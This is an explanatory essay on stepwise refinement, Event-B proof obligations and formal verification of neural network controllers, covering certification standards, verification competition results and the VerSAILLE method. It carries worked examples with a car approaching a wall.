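# Stepwise refinement and the safety of systems with learned components

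## What does stepwise refinement guarantee?

Stepwise refinement is a method of developing software, or a machine that software controls, through a series of increasingly detailed descriptions. The first description is short and leaves most design questions open. Each later one settles some of them, and the last is detailed enough to run. At every step the developers prove that the new description permits nothing that the previous one ruled out, so any harm ruled out by the first description is also ruled out in the finished product. Railway engineers have built safety software for driverless metros this way since the 1990s. A neural network fits the method badly because its behaviour comes from training instead of being derived from a more abstract description. Whether the guarantee can still cover such a component depends on what the guarantee consists of, which takes a few definitions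 and a short proof to explain.

### States, behaviours and specifications

A *state* is everything about a system at one moment that matters for the purpose at hand. For a car on a straight road with a wall at the end, the state may be just the distance p from the car to the wall, in metres. A *behaviour* is the sequence of states that a system passes through, such as 10, 8, 6, 4 and so on. A *specification* is the set of behaviours that the system is allowed to show.

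Such a set is usually infinite, so it can't be written out in full. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) describes it with a small abstract program, which consists of some starting states and a rule for which states may follow which. The rule may allow many successors to the same state, which is called *nondeterminism*. Nondeterminism can represent a decision the designer has postponed or something outside the designer's control, such as the weather or another driver's actions.

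Suppose the car's controller picks a velocity v every T seconds, in metres per second, and keeps to it until the next pick. A negative v takes the car towards the wall. After T seconds the car is at p + Tv. It must never touch the wall, so p has to stay above 0. One specification that achieves this starts with p above 0 and, at each pick, permits any v for which

p + Tv > 0.

With T = 0.5, picking v = −15 at p = 10 takes the car to 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 metres, and the specification allows it. At p = 5 the same pick would take the car to 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, well inside the wall, and the specification forbids it. An abstract controller of this kind, which permits every action proved safe in the current state, is a *control envelope*. It leaves the driving style open. A car that never moves stays inside the envelope, and so does one that charges at the wall and stops just short. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer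 (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use an envelope for a car that chooses its acceleration, where differential equations govern the motion. (Here the velocity is constant between picks, so a car that is clear of the wall at both ends of an interval is clear of it throughout.)

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. In Abadi and Lamport's definition, if a behaviour violates the property, some finite initial part of it already shows the violation, and no continuation can repair it. "The car never crashes" is a safety property, because nothing the car does after a crash can undo it. A *liveness*, or progress, property requires that something good eventually happens. "The car eventually comes within three metres of the wall" is a liveness property, because a car that hasn't got there after an hour may still do so later.

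The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. By induction, it holds for as long as the system runs. The complete safety proof for the abstract car is that p > 0 is itself an invariant. It holds at the start, and every step replaces p with p + Tv, which the envelope requires to be positive.

### Refinement as inclusion

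One specification *refines* another, in the definition that Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give, when every behaviour that it permits is also one that the other permits. So refinement is set inclusion. A property of this sort is a set of behaviours too, and a system satisfies it when all the system's behaviours lie in the set. Write A for the behaviours of the abstract system, C for those of the concrete one and P for the safety property. Then:

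1. A ⊆ P, by the safety proof for the abstract system.
2. C ⊆ A, because C refines A.
3. Therefore C ⊆ P.

If a still more detailed system D refines C, then D ⊆ C, and D ⊆ P follows in the same way. The chain can be any length, and developers compare each description only with the one directly above it.

A controller that always picks v = −p, again with T = 0.5, drives towards the wall at 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and at 5 metres per second when it is 5 metres away. Every half-second halves the distance, because p + 0.5 × (−p) = p/2. Half of a positive number is positive, so the controller never leaves the envelope, and the proof applies to it. Nobody has to repeat the induction or find out why the designer liked this rule. Nothing in the three lines depends on how C chooses, so they look promising for controllers that no one designed by hand.

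In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) treats what an algorithm must achieve as a program too, one more abstract than the algorithm itself. Proving the algorithm correct means proving that it implements this abstract program. In his logic, that claim is an implication between two formulas, together with a substitution that translates the variables of one program into those of the other.

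### Proving inclusion one step at a time

Nobody can check infinitely many infinite behaviours individually, and the two systems may not even have the same kind of state. A queue might be described abstractly as a sequence of waiting items, while the program keeps an array and a couple of counters. Abadi and Lamport deal with both difficulties through a *refinement mapping*, a function that translates each concrete state into an abstract one. It must send concrete starting states to abstract starting states, and each concrete step either to a permitted abstract step or to no change at all. It must also preserve what an outside observer can see. Translating any concrete behaviour state by state with such a function produces an abstract behaviour, so the proof only has to consider each state and its successor.

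A *simulation relation* serves the same purpose but is less restrictive, because it lets one concrete state correspond to several abstract ones. Suppose abstract state a corresponds to concrete state w, and the concrete system moves from w to w′. The proof must show that the abstract system can get from a, in at most one step, to some state a′ that corresponds to w′. Repeating this for every concrete step builds an abstract behaviour that corresponds to the concrete one.

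Inclusion can hold even where no refinement mapping exists, so a developer who fails to find a mapping cannot conclude that the refinement is wrong. Abadi and Lamport describe two systems that each display ten arbitrary values in turn. The abstract system picks all ten before it displays any, while the concrete system picks each value as it displays it. An observer cannot tell them apart, but no function of the concrete state can produce the abstract state, because the abstract state already contains values that the concrete system has not yet picked. Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding a *prophecy variable* to the concrete description, which holds choices still to come. (A *history variable*, which records the past, handles the opposite case.) They prove that under three technical conditions, adding history and prophecy variables always makes a mapping possible, and that well-written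 specifications of pure safety properties meet these conditions. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* later obtained a completeness result that does not require two of the three conditions.

### The proof obligations of Event-B

Event-B is a modelling language that engineers can use to apply this reasoning. In *Controlling Cars on a Bridge* (2011), Event-B's inventor, the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial, compares refinement to an outside observer who "zooms in" to see more detail. An Event-B model, called a machine, has variables, invariants and events. An event has a *guard*, the condition under which it can occur, and a *before-after predicate*, which relates the variables' values before the event to their values afterwards. Many events also have parameters. The abstract car is a machine with one variable p, one invariant p > 0 and one event *move* with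 a parameter v. The guard of *move* is p + Tv > 0, and its before-after predicate is p′ = p + Tv, where the prime marks the new value.

From such a model a tool generates *proof obligations*, the formulas that somebody or some program has to prove. Abrial and Hoang (2008), in *Reference Card*, list them. Write a for the abstract variables, x for the parameters of the abstract event, I for the abstract invariant, G for the guard and B for the before-after predicate. Leaving out facts about constants, invariant preservation is

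I(a) ∧ G(a, x) ∧ B(a, x, a′) ⇒ I(a′).

For *move*, this means proving that if p > 0, p + Tv > 0 and p′ = p + Tv, then p′ > 0. The proof is trivial because the guard already requires p + Tv > 0.

The next step is to refine the machine. Suppose the real car cannot measure p and has only an odometer, which shows the distance d the car has covered since it started 10 metres from the wall. The concrete machine has the variable d and two events. *Advance* can occur when d + 2 < 10; the car drives towards the wall at 4 metres per second for half a second, so d′ = d + 2. *Hold* can occur when d + 2 ≥ 10; the car stands still and d′ = d.

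Abstract and concrete machines now speak of different things, and a *linking invariant* connects them: p = 10 − d. The parameter v has disappeared, so the developer also supplies a *witness* that names the abstract velocity each concrete event stands for, −4 for *advance* and 0 for *hold*. Write w for the concrete variables, y for the parameters of the concrete event, J for the linking invariant, H for the concrete guard, C for the concrete before-after predicate and W for the witnesses. Guard strengthening is

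I(a) ∧ J(a, w) ∧ H(w, y) ∧ W ⇒ G(a, x).

In words, whenever the concrete event can occur, the abstract event could have occurred too. For *advance*, p + 0.5 × (−4) equals 10 − d − 2, which the concrete guard ensures is positive. For *hold*, the abstract guard with v = 0 reduces to p > 0. The odometer machine relies on the abstract invariant for this, which was proved one level up and now serves as an assumption.

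A permitted event could still have the wrong effect, and the simulation obligation excludes that:

I(a) ∧ J(a, w) ∧ H(w, y) ∧ W ∧ C(w, y, w′) ⇒ B(a, x, a′).

*Advance* adds 2 to d and so subtracts 2 from p, as *move* does with v = −4. Finally, the linking invariant must still hold after the step. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, treat this as invariant preservation for the concrete machine, with the conclusion J(a′, w′). Here p′ = p − 2 and d′ = d + 2 give p′ = 10 − d′. The linking invariant therefore serves as the simulation relation. The car drives from 10 metres to 8, 6, 4 and 2, where it stops permanently.

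With these obligations, a developer can catch small mistakes. If the programmer had written d + 2 ≤ 10 in the guard of *advance*, guard strengthening would fail at d = 8, where p + Tv is exactly 0 and the car touches the wall. The failed proof identifies the state where the error occurs. Another obligation, feasibility, requires at least one outcome to satisfy the event's before-after predicate. Without it, a developer could write an event with a contradictory effect and prove anything about it, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

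Software should check formulas like these where possible. *pyeb* (Cataño, 2025) generates them from models written in Python and passes them to Z3, an automatic theorem prover. Cataño's binary search takes three machines and 180 lines.

Kobayashi and colleagues' model of a car that has to pull over and stop at a marked spot has the same structure at a more realistic scale. Its most abstract machine has one event besides initialisation, and that event's guard requires the next position and velocity to leave room to brake before the spot. As with *move*, proving that the event preserves the invariant is then trivial, because the hard part is left to guard strengthening in the more detailed machines. There, somebody has to show that the actual switching rules and braking manoeuvres meet the abstract guard.

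### From Wirth to the Paris metro

*Program development by stepwise refinement* (Wirth, 1971) described the practice. Ralph-Johan Back's 1978 doctoral thesis turned it into a calculus, in which a developer transforms a specification into a program through steps that each preserve correctness. Carroll Morgan later tied that calculus to Z, a specification notation whose groundwork Abrial had laid. According to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), Abrial moved on from Z to the B method, which takes a specification all the way to code. Event-B grew out of B in the mid-1990s and extended it from software to whole systems, including hardware and operating procedures.

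The best-known success of B is line 14 of the Paris metro, which has run without drivers since October 1998. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that its safety software consisted of over 110,000 lines of B, which developers translated into 86,000 lines of Ada. It also reports that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, whether in validation, on-site testing or more than twenty years of operation. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software was still in service after the line's latest extension. Lecomte and his colleagues also work for CLEARSY, which develops the proof tool, so these are a vendor's accounts of its own success, although a serious fault on a driverless metro would have been hard to keep quiet.

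Lecomte and colleagues also break down a typical automatic train pilot. It has 233 abstract machines, 46 intermediate refinements and 213 implementations, and generates 23,000 proof obligations. The prover handles 83 per cent of them automatically, which leaves nearly 4,000 for people. With only 46 intermediate refinements for 213 implementations, most parts of the program must go from specification to code in a single step. Such projects mostly don't use the long chains of refinements found in textbook examples. A project that did need many levels went less well. With the chip maker STMicroelectronics, the same company worked out a proven path from specification to circuit description. The circuits passed their tests, but engineers had to specify the target system several tens of times in growing detail, and no one adopted the technology.

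### Progress, averages and secrets

The three-line argument works for any property that is a set of behaviours, including progress properties such as "the lift eventually comes down again". Progress therefore carries over if the developers have proved inclusion for complete, infinite runs. The step-by-step obligations for safety are not enough to prove this, because they match each concrete step with either an abstract step or no change. A concrete system that makes invisible steps forever therefore matches an abstract system that has stopped.

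Schneider, Treharne and colleagues (2014), in *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement*, describe a lift with two events, going to the top and going to the ground floor. A refinement adds doors that open and close, and the lift can move only while they are closed. The refinement is correct with respect to safety. But once the lift is at the top, the doors may open and close forever, or the system may get stuck with the doors open, so the people inside never reach the ground floor.

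Event-B has further obligations for the endless doors. The developer labels a new event *convergent* and names a *variant*, a quantity n that must be a natural number whenever the event can occur and that the event must decrease:

n ∈ ℕ and n′ < n.

A natural number cannot decrease forever, so an event that always lowers one, called a variant, cannot occur forever unless other events intervene. For the lift, let k be the number of times the doors may still open before the next journey, and let n be 2k, plus 1 while the doors are open. Opening lowers 2k by 2 and adds 1, and closing removes that 1, so each lowers n by one. Showing that the system cannot get stuck requires a separate proof that some event can always occur. Developers can postpone the variant to a later refinement. Schneider and colleagues, for example, build a vending machine in four stages. Customers could in principle insert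 coins forever before the last stage, which tightens the guard on payment and so yields a decreasing variant.

None of this ensures that the car moves, because its envelope permits v = 0 forever. The abstract system guarantees no progress that a refinement could inherit, so a car that stays parked is a correct refinement.

Refinement does not preserve probabilities either. An envelope that permits both v = 0 and v = −15 at p = 10 assigns no probability to either, and a refinement may pick −15 every time. Nor does refinement preserve averages. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of requiring that the mean response time over all runs of a system be at most one second. Suppose a system can answer in either 0.2 or 1.4 seconds, with a mean of 0.8. A version that always takes 1.4 seconds is a refinement because it permits nothing new, but it breaks the requirement. Refinement would preserve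 a limit of 1.5 seconds on every response. Proving that a car hits the wall less than once in a million trips requires a notion of refinement that tracks probabilities as well as possibilities.

Refinement can also fail to preserve secrecy, for a related reason. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left open. Someone who sees a 1 learns nothing about the secret, because the system could output 1 whatever the secret was. One refinement always outputs the secret bit. The original system allowed each of this refinement's behaviours, but it kept the secret only because it allowed others too, and a refinement can remove those. Similarly, if the car is a delivery van, it might approach the wall at 2 metres per second when it carries cash and at 3 when it does not. It would never leave the envelope, but anyone at the roadside could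 tell whether it was carrying cash.

Clarkson and Schneider use the term *hyperproperties* for requirements on the whole set of behaviours, as opposed to requirements on each behaviour separately. They work out exactly which hyperproperties refinement preserves. For example, it preserves the requirement that any two runs that look alike to an outsider at the start continue to look alike, because removing runs cannot create a pair that violates it. The van's designer could add this requirement to the abstract specification and then refine safely, but the envelope would have to change first. It lets two vans that start at the same spot drive off at different speeds, and the requirement rules out every open choice that an outsider can see.

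## Why does a neural network not fit into a chain of refinements?

The inclusion argument would also apply to a neural network, however its weights were produced, if someone could prove that all its behaviours lie inside the envelope. Engineers who work by refinement build such a proof step by step as they develop the system, but training produces no steps from which to build one.

### Training and derivation

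A neural network is a function made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The most common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

Suppose a developer wants a network g to drive the car from the previous section, with the distance p as input and the velocity v as output. She records what a careful driver does at 10,000 positions and scores the network by the mean squared difference between its velocities and the driver's. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them all slightly, thousands of times over, so as to lower the score. With w for the weights, L(w) for the score and η for a small step size, each adjustment is

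w′ = w − η∇L(w),

where the gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which the score rises fastest.

Training also produces a series of versions, but no version has to refine the one before it. An adjustment that makes the car smoother at 8 metres may make it too fast at 3, and nobody proves anything about the change. The score is only the average squared error over the 10,000 positions. Say the driver always picks v = −p. One network always picks −p + 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01 everywhere. It never touches the wall, because p + 0.5 × (−p + 0.1) is p/2 + 0.05. Another network copies the driver perfectly at 9,999 of the positions but picks −15 at p = 5, where the driver picks −5, and hits the wall. Its squared error is 100 there and 0 elsewhere, so it has the same average as the first network. Positions outside the 10,000 don't affect the score. Training by trial and error, where the score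 is the average reward over many attempts, has the same weakness.

Training also leaves the network's parts without any stated meaning. In the odometer machine, the linking invariant p = 10 − d defines what the variable d means, and the proof obligations rely on it. A network computes hundreds or millions of intermediate values, and nobody has written down how any of them relates to the distance from the wall. Without linking invariants for the layers, the proof has to go from the envelope to the finished weights in one step. The metro software that Lecomte and colleagues describe also often went from specification to code in one step, but programmers had written each part to meet its own specification.

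### Requirements traced down to code

Certification rules for software are written for code derived from requirements. Aviation authorities judge airborne software by a standard called DO-178C, or ED-12C in Europe. Developers must trace each system requirement to software requirements, then to more detailed ones, and finally to source code. They must also trace in the opposite direction and remove or justify any code that no requirement accounts for. For the most critical software, tests based on the requirements must exercise every decision in the code. This process is weaker than refinement because reviews and tests can replace proofs, but the chain of documents has the same structure.

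A network can pass these checks without anyone learning much about it. Its code is a short loop of multiplications and additions, which a developer can trace to the requirement "evaluate the network", and a few tests will run every line. But the aircraft's behavior depends on the weights, and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37 rather than 0.52. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes learned functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

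New rules are taking a long time. A joint committee of American and European standards bodies has worked on the problem since 2019. One of its first documents, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyses why engineers cannot rely on existing standards when they use AI. The committee's machine learning standard, ED-324, was due in June 2026, according to slides from August 2025 (SAE International, 2025). EUROCAE's web page for the European half of the committee, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, was to adapt them to individual branches of aviation.

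Standards in other industries differ in how far they cover neural networks. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* notes that IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, does not consider neural networks in safety systems. Carmakers have a new document, ISO/PAS 8800, while ISO/IEC 24029 and 5469 deal with neural networks and AI more generally. These documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. A safety engineer first states a requirement, for example that a temperature must never exceed 60°C. A control engineer makes it precise, and a specialist in formal methods turns it into a formula that a tool can check. According to the paper, the three often need several rounds, partly because their fields use different languages. This process works only if the requirement can be written as a formula.

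### When nobody can write the specification

For the car's controller, the condition p + Tv > 0 is a complete safety specification. The only difficulty is that nobody derived the network from it.

Now suppose the car has a camera instead of an odometer, and a network must determine from the picture how far away the wall is, or whether a pedestrian is in the road. The linking invariant p = 10 − d took one line because simple arithmetic connects the odometer reading to the distance. For the camera, the invariant would have to connect millions of pixel values to the distance. For the pedestrian, it would have to hold for exactly those pictures that show one, including pedestrians in heavy rain, behind a pram or half hidden by a van. If we could write that formula, we would hardly need to train a network. Labelled pictures give the formula's value only for the pictures that were labelled.

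Engineers therefore often prove a property that they can write down, such as *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. For a picture x and a small distance δ, every picture x′ less than δ away from x must get the same label as x. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu point out that such guarantees cover only small regions around individual points. They suggest grouping similar examples with the same label and verifying larger regions around the centres of the groups.

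The region that a robustness proof covers can be very small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a network recognises indoor objects while the camera moves. The movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a four-thousandth of a degree. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 cases, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. A robot's camera moves much further between one picture and the next than the camera in this test. And if the network mislabels the original picture, a robustness proof only establishes that it mislabels the neighbouring ones as well.

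Even with a faster verifier, the specification would still be missing. Contracts for perception, covered in a later section, address this problem by starting from the controller that uses the camera's output.

### Searching for a counterexample

For networks that do have a specification, the usual remedy is *neural network verification*. The developer states a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, and a program called a verifier must check whether any input satisfies P but produces an output that violates Q. If such an input exists, the verifier should return it as a counterexample; otherwise, the network satisfies Q for every input that satisfies P. In the usual notation, which *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) also uses, Q instead describes the bad outputs, so a proof shows that no input satisfying P produces an output satisfying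 Q.

For the car, P could be 0 < p ≤ 10, and Q could be

0 < p + 0.5 × g(p) ≤ 10.

The left half of Q is the guard of the abstract event *move*, with the network's choice in place of v. The right half keeps the car from backing out of the range that the proof covers. If no counterexample exists, 0 < p ≤ 10 is an invariant of the car under the network's control. Teuber and colleagues stress that facts about a network's inputs and outputs are not enough to show that a physical system is safe, because they leave out how the system moves. Here Q, which the developer took from the envelope, accounts for the motion.

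The same query can serve other purposes. Engineers at CERN wanted to know whether a network that controls a cooling tower could ever run the fan within a certain range of speeds, so they had the verifier check the claim that the speed always lies outside that range. A counterexample would be an input for which the network runs the fan within the range.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how a verifier works. Let

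f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x from 0 to 2, with the claim that f(x) is at most 1. A counterexample would be an x in this range with f(x) > 1. Each neuron is either on, so that it passes its input through unchanged, or off, so that it outputs 0. Once it is settled which neurons are on, f is a straight line, and a straight line is easy to check:

- With both neurons on, x lies between 1 and 2, and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.
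- With only the first neuron on, x lies between 0 and 1, and f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- With only the second neuron on, x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1, which is impossible.
- With both neurons off, x = 0 and f(x) = 0.

None of the cases contains a counterexample, so the claim holds. Testing 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 would have suggested the same answer but would not have covered the numbers in between.

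With n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, because each additional neuron doubles the number. For 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰. Many combinations, like the third one above, are impossible, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting. On the range from 0 to 2, the first neuron's input is never negative, so the neuron is always on and needs no case distinction. For the second neuron, the verifier can use a straight line that never rises above the ReLU curve. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, and therefore

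f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1).

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 2 at x = 2, which is too high to prove the claim. With α = 1, it is 1 for every x, which completes the proof without any splitting. Any slope in the permitted range gives a true bound, so a bad choice makes the result less precise but never wrong. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, tunes these slopes throughout the network by gradient ascent, which is similar to the procedure that trains networks. It splits cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

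Still, no known method is fast on every network. Both Corsi and colleagues and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) point out that the query is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, which here means running the network on the proposed counterexample. Such a problem is NP-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class.

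The query is this hard because 3-SAT can be translated into it. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". In the translation, each network input lies between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or c", a neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if at least one of the three is true and 1 if all are false. (For a negated variable, 1 − c replaces c.) The first output subtracts all these values from 1, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Fractional inputs such as 0.5 could also bring it to 1, even when no choice of true and false satisfies the clauses. To rule these out, two more neurons for each variable x compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and a second output adds these up. Some input gives a first output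 of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 exactly when the clauses can all hold together, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Ladner and colleagues include a test set built on this idea, with up to 100 variables per network. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems, so NP-completeness doesn't make every query infeasible. But difficulty can depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Another test set contains networks rewritten so that fewer of their neurons are always on or always off, while their outputs stay exactly the same. The two strongest tools still solved every problem in this set, but most of the others left at least a fifth unsolved.

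### How large a network, and over which inputs?

The yearly competition shows what verifiers can do. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 sets of problems in the main track and 9 in a second one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams took part in 2026, with 24 sets in the main track and 6 in the second. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems by proof or counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months.

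Results for queries about small changes to a single input should be kept separate from those for queries about a whole range of inputs. A controller needs the second kind. The table gives the best result that any tool achieved in 2026.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs in each query | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | changes to one photo, from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |
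| Small-image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | wide ranges of 5 flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | the entire bounded state space, 2 to 6 variables | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | the whole square from −2 to 2 in 2 variables | 32 of 32 |

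The number of parameters is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle. Some of the lattice networks are enormous, but most of their weights are zero and they have only two inputs. A verifier can split the input ranges and check each piece separately. Halving every range gives 4 pieces for two inputs and 32 for five, but 2³⁰⁷² for the small images, which have 3,072 input values. This is why verification of large image networks covers only small changes to a single picture, while verifiers can cover whole input ranges for networks with a handful of inputs.

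The advisory networks also show that verification tools have improved. When researchers first verified these networks, single queries took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each.

Results near the limits of what verifiers can handle are less certain. On small vision transformers, which share a type of architecture with current language models, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problem sets. The makers of the transformer set had removed most of the problems for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof there would seldom be caught. Training networks to be easy to verify helps but has drawbacks. On six image classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN ran out of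 time on about 5 per cent of 60,000 queries, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The classifier with the highest share of certified answers labelled 84 per cent of its test images correctly, but the verifier could certify correct and robust answers for only 66 per cent.

Verifying a controller together with the physical system it controls is even harder. The usual tools compute a set containing every state the system could be in after one control step, then start the next step from that set. To keep the computation manageable, they make each set somewhat too large, and the excess builds up. Sasaki and colleagues report that no network in the 2026 competition for such closed loops had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. All four tools proved that a car would keep a safe distance for 5 seconds when the car ahead suddenly slowed down, for starting speeds within a band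 of 0.2. For a small drone, one tool took 33 seconds, while another split the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. A third could prove the result only for a far smaller set of starting states. No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft would keep to its speed limit for 40 seconds.

The same twelve benchmarks had been in use the year before, and the results barely changed apart from some faster running times. Teuber and colleagues object to the time limits in particular, because the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. An invariant has no time limit, which is a good reason to keep the envelope in the proof.

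Corsi and colleagues say that no existing verifier can handle a network close to the size of a modern foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. A robot policy built on such a model may also take in camera images and spoken instructions, which nobody can specify completely.

### Four responses

Developers have four main ways of dealing with this. They can prove that the finished network stays inside the envelope, if the network is small and the envelope is known. They can tolerate a bounded deviation from a verified controller, if the safety proof allows for it. They can write a contract that specifies the network's guarantees and the assumptions behind them, and use it to prove the rest of the system safe. Or they can add a run-time monitor that stops any action outside the envelope.

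## Can a trained network be proved to refine an abstract controller?

A trained network can be proved to refine an abstract controller if the network is small and someone has already proved an envelope safe. VerSAILLE, a method developed by Teuber and colleagues, divides the work between two programs. A theorem prover handles the physical motion without access to the network, and a network verifier handles the network without a description of the motion. A formula derived from the envelope connects the two by specifying which actions are permitted in each state.

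### Control and motion in one language

The car in the earlier sections kept a constant velocity between picks, so p + Tv was enough to describe its motion. Real vehicles accelerate, and their motion follows differential equations. *Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, describes control decisions and continuous motion together in a *hybrid program*, which has these parts:

- x := e gives x the value of e, and x := ∗ gives it any value at all.
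- ?Q lets a run continue only if Q is true.
- x′ = f(x) & Q lets x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time, as long as Q stays true.
- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs one of the two, and α∗ repeats α any number of times, including zero.

In dL the prime marks a rate of change. New values carry a plus sign instead, as in v⁺.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes the car and its envelope in two lines:

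ctrl = v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0)

plant = t := 0; (p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T)

The controller picks any velocity that passes the test. The car then moves at that velocity until the clock t reaches T at the latest, so the controller may also react sooner. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and the car's safety becomes

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)∗] p > 0.

The loop can stop after any number of rounds, and the motion can stop after any fraction of a second, so "after every run" covers every moment of a journey of any length. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL, proves the formula by induction, again with p > 0 as the invariant. Because T remains a symbol, one proof covers every reaction time.

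An extension of dL can also express refinement. Prebet and Platzer (2024), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, define α ≤ β to be true in a state if β can reach every state that α can reach from there. Safety then passes from β to α by an axiom:

α ≤ β → ([β]φ → [α]φ).

This is the inclusion argument from the first section in a single line. Since α ≤ β is a formula, it can be true in some states and false in others, and a developer can write p > 0 → α ≤ β to require refinement only while the car is clear of the wall. The network's behavior at p = −3 then doesn't matter. Prebet and Platzer needed four hours and about 300 lines of code to add refinement to the core of KeYmaera X. They kept the core small because the correctness of every proof depends on it.

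### From the envelope to a query

A network can be written as a hybrid program, but dL's proof rules are not meant for thousands of weights. VerSAILLE therefore uses a technique called ModelPlex to extract from the envelope only what a network verifier needs.

ModelPlex starts from the question of whether the envelope could have turned the old values of the variables into the new ones. For the car, this is

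⟨ctrl⟩(p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺),

where ⟨α⟩φ means that at least one run of α ends with φ true. Applying dL's proof rules removes the program piece by piece. The assignment v := ∗ becomes "there is some v", the test becomes a condition on that v, and v has to equal v⁺. Leaving the clock aside, what remains is ordinary arithmetic:

p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0.

The controller must not change the car's position directly, and the velocity it picks must pass the envelope's test. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, ModelPlex only has to analyse one pass through the loop, and a correctness theorem guarantees that the resulting formula preserves safety. Engineers can evaluate such a formula while a system is running (covered in a later section), but VerSAILLE uses it before deployment, for all states at once.

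The query asks for a state inside the invariant in which the network g breaks the formula:

p > 0 ∧ p + T × g(p) ≤ 0.

The controller that always picks −p refines the envelope when T = 0.5, as the first section showed, so no counterexample exists. When T = 1, the second condition becomes 0 ≤ 0 and every position is a counterexample, because a car that holds this velocity for a full second arrives exactly at the wall. After retraining the network, a developer only has to repeat the query, since the proof about the envelope doesn't involve the network.

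### The soundness theorem

Write φ for the initial condition, ψ for the safety condition, I for the invariant and M for the formula from ModelPlex. The theorem has five hypotheses:

1. φ → [(ctrl; plant)∗]ψ is valid, which means true in every state.
2. I is an inductive invariant of this system.
3. M is correct: if it holds for some old and new values, ctrl has a run from the old to the new ones.
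4. g is a feed-forward network with *piecewise Noetherian* activation functions.
5. A sound verifier finds no input for which I is true and g violates M.

Then φ → [(g; plant)∗]ψ is valid too.

The conclusion treats the network as part of a hybrid program. Teuber and colleagues construct this part, called the network's *nondeterministic mirror*, so that it assigns arbitrary values to the outputs and then tests whether the network computes those values. If no values could pass the test, the mirror would have no runs and would trivially refine everything, like the contradictory event in Event-B. This can't happen because a network always produces an output.

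The proof is an induction over control rounds. Suppose I holds and the network computes an action. By hypothesis 5, M holds for the old and new values, and by hypothesis 3 the envelope could have chosen the same action. Whatever motion follows, the system could have reached the same state under the envelope. So I holds again, and so does ψ.

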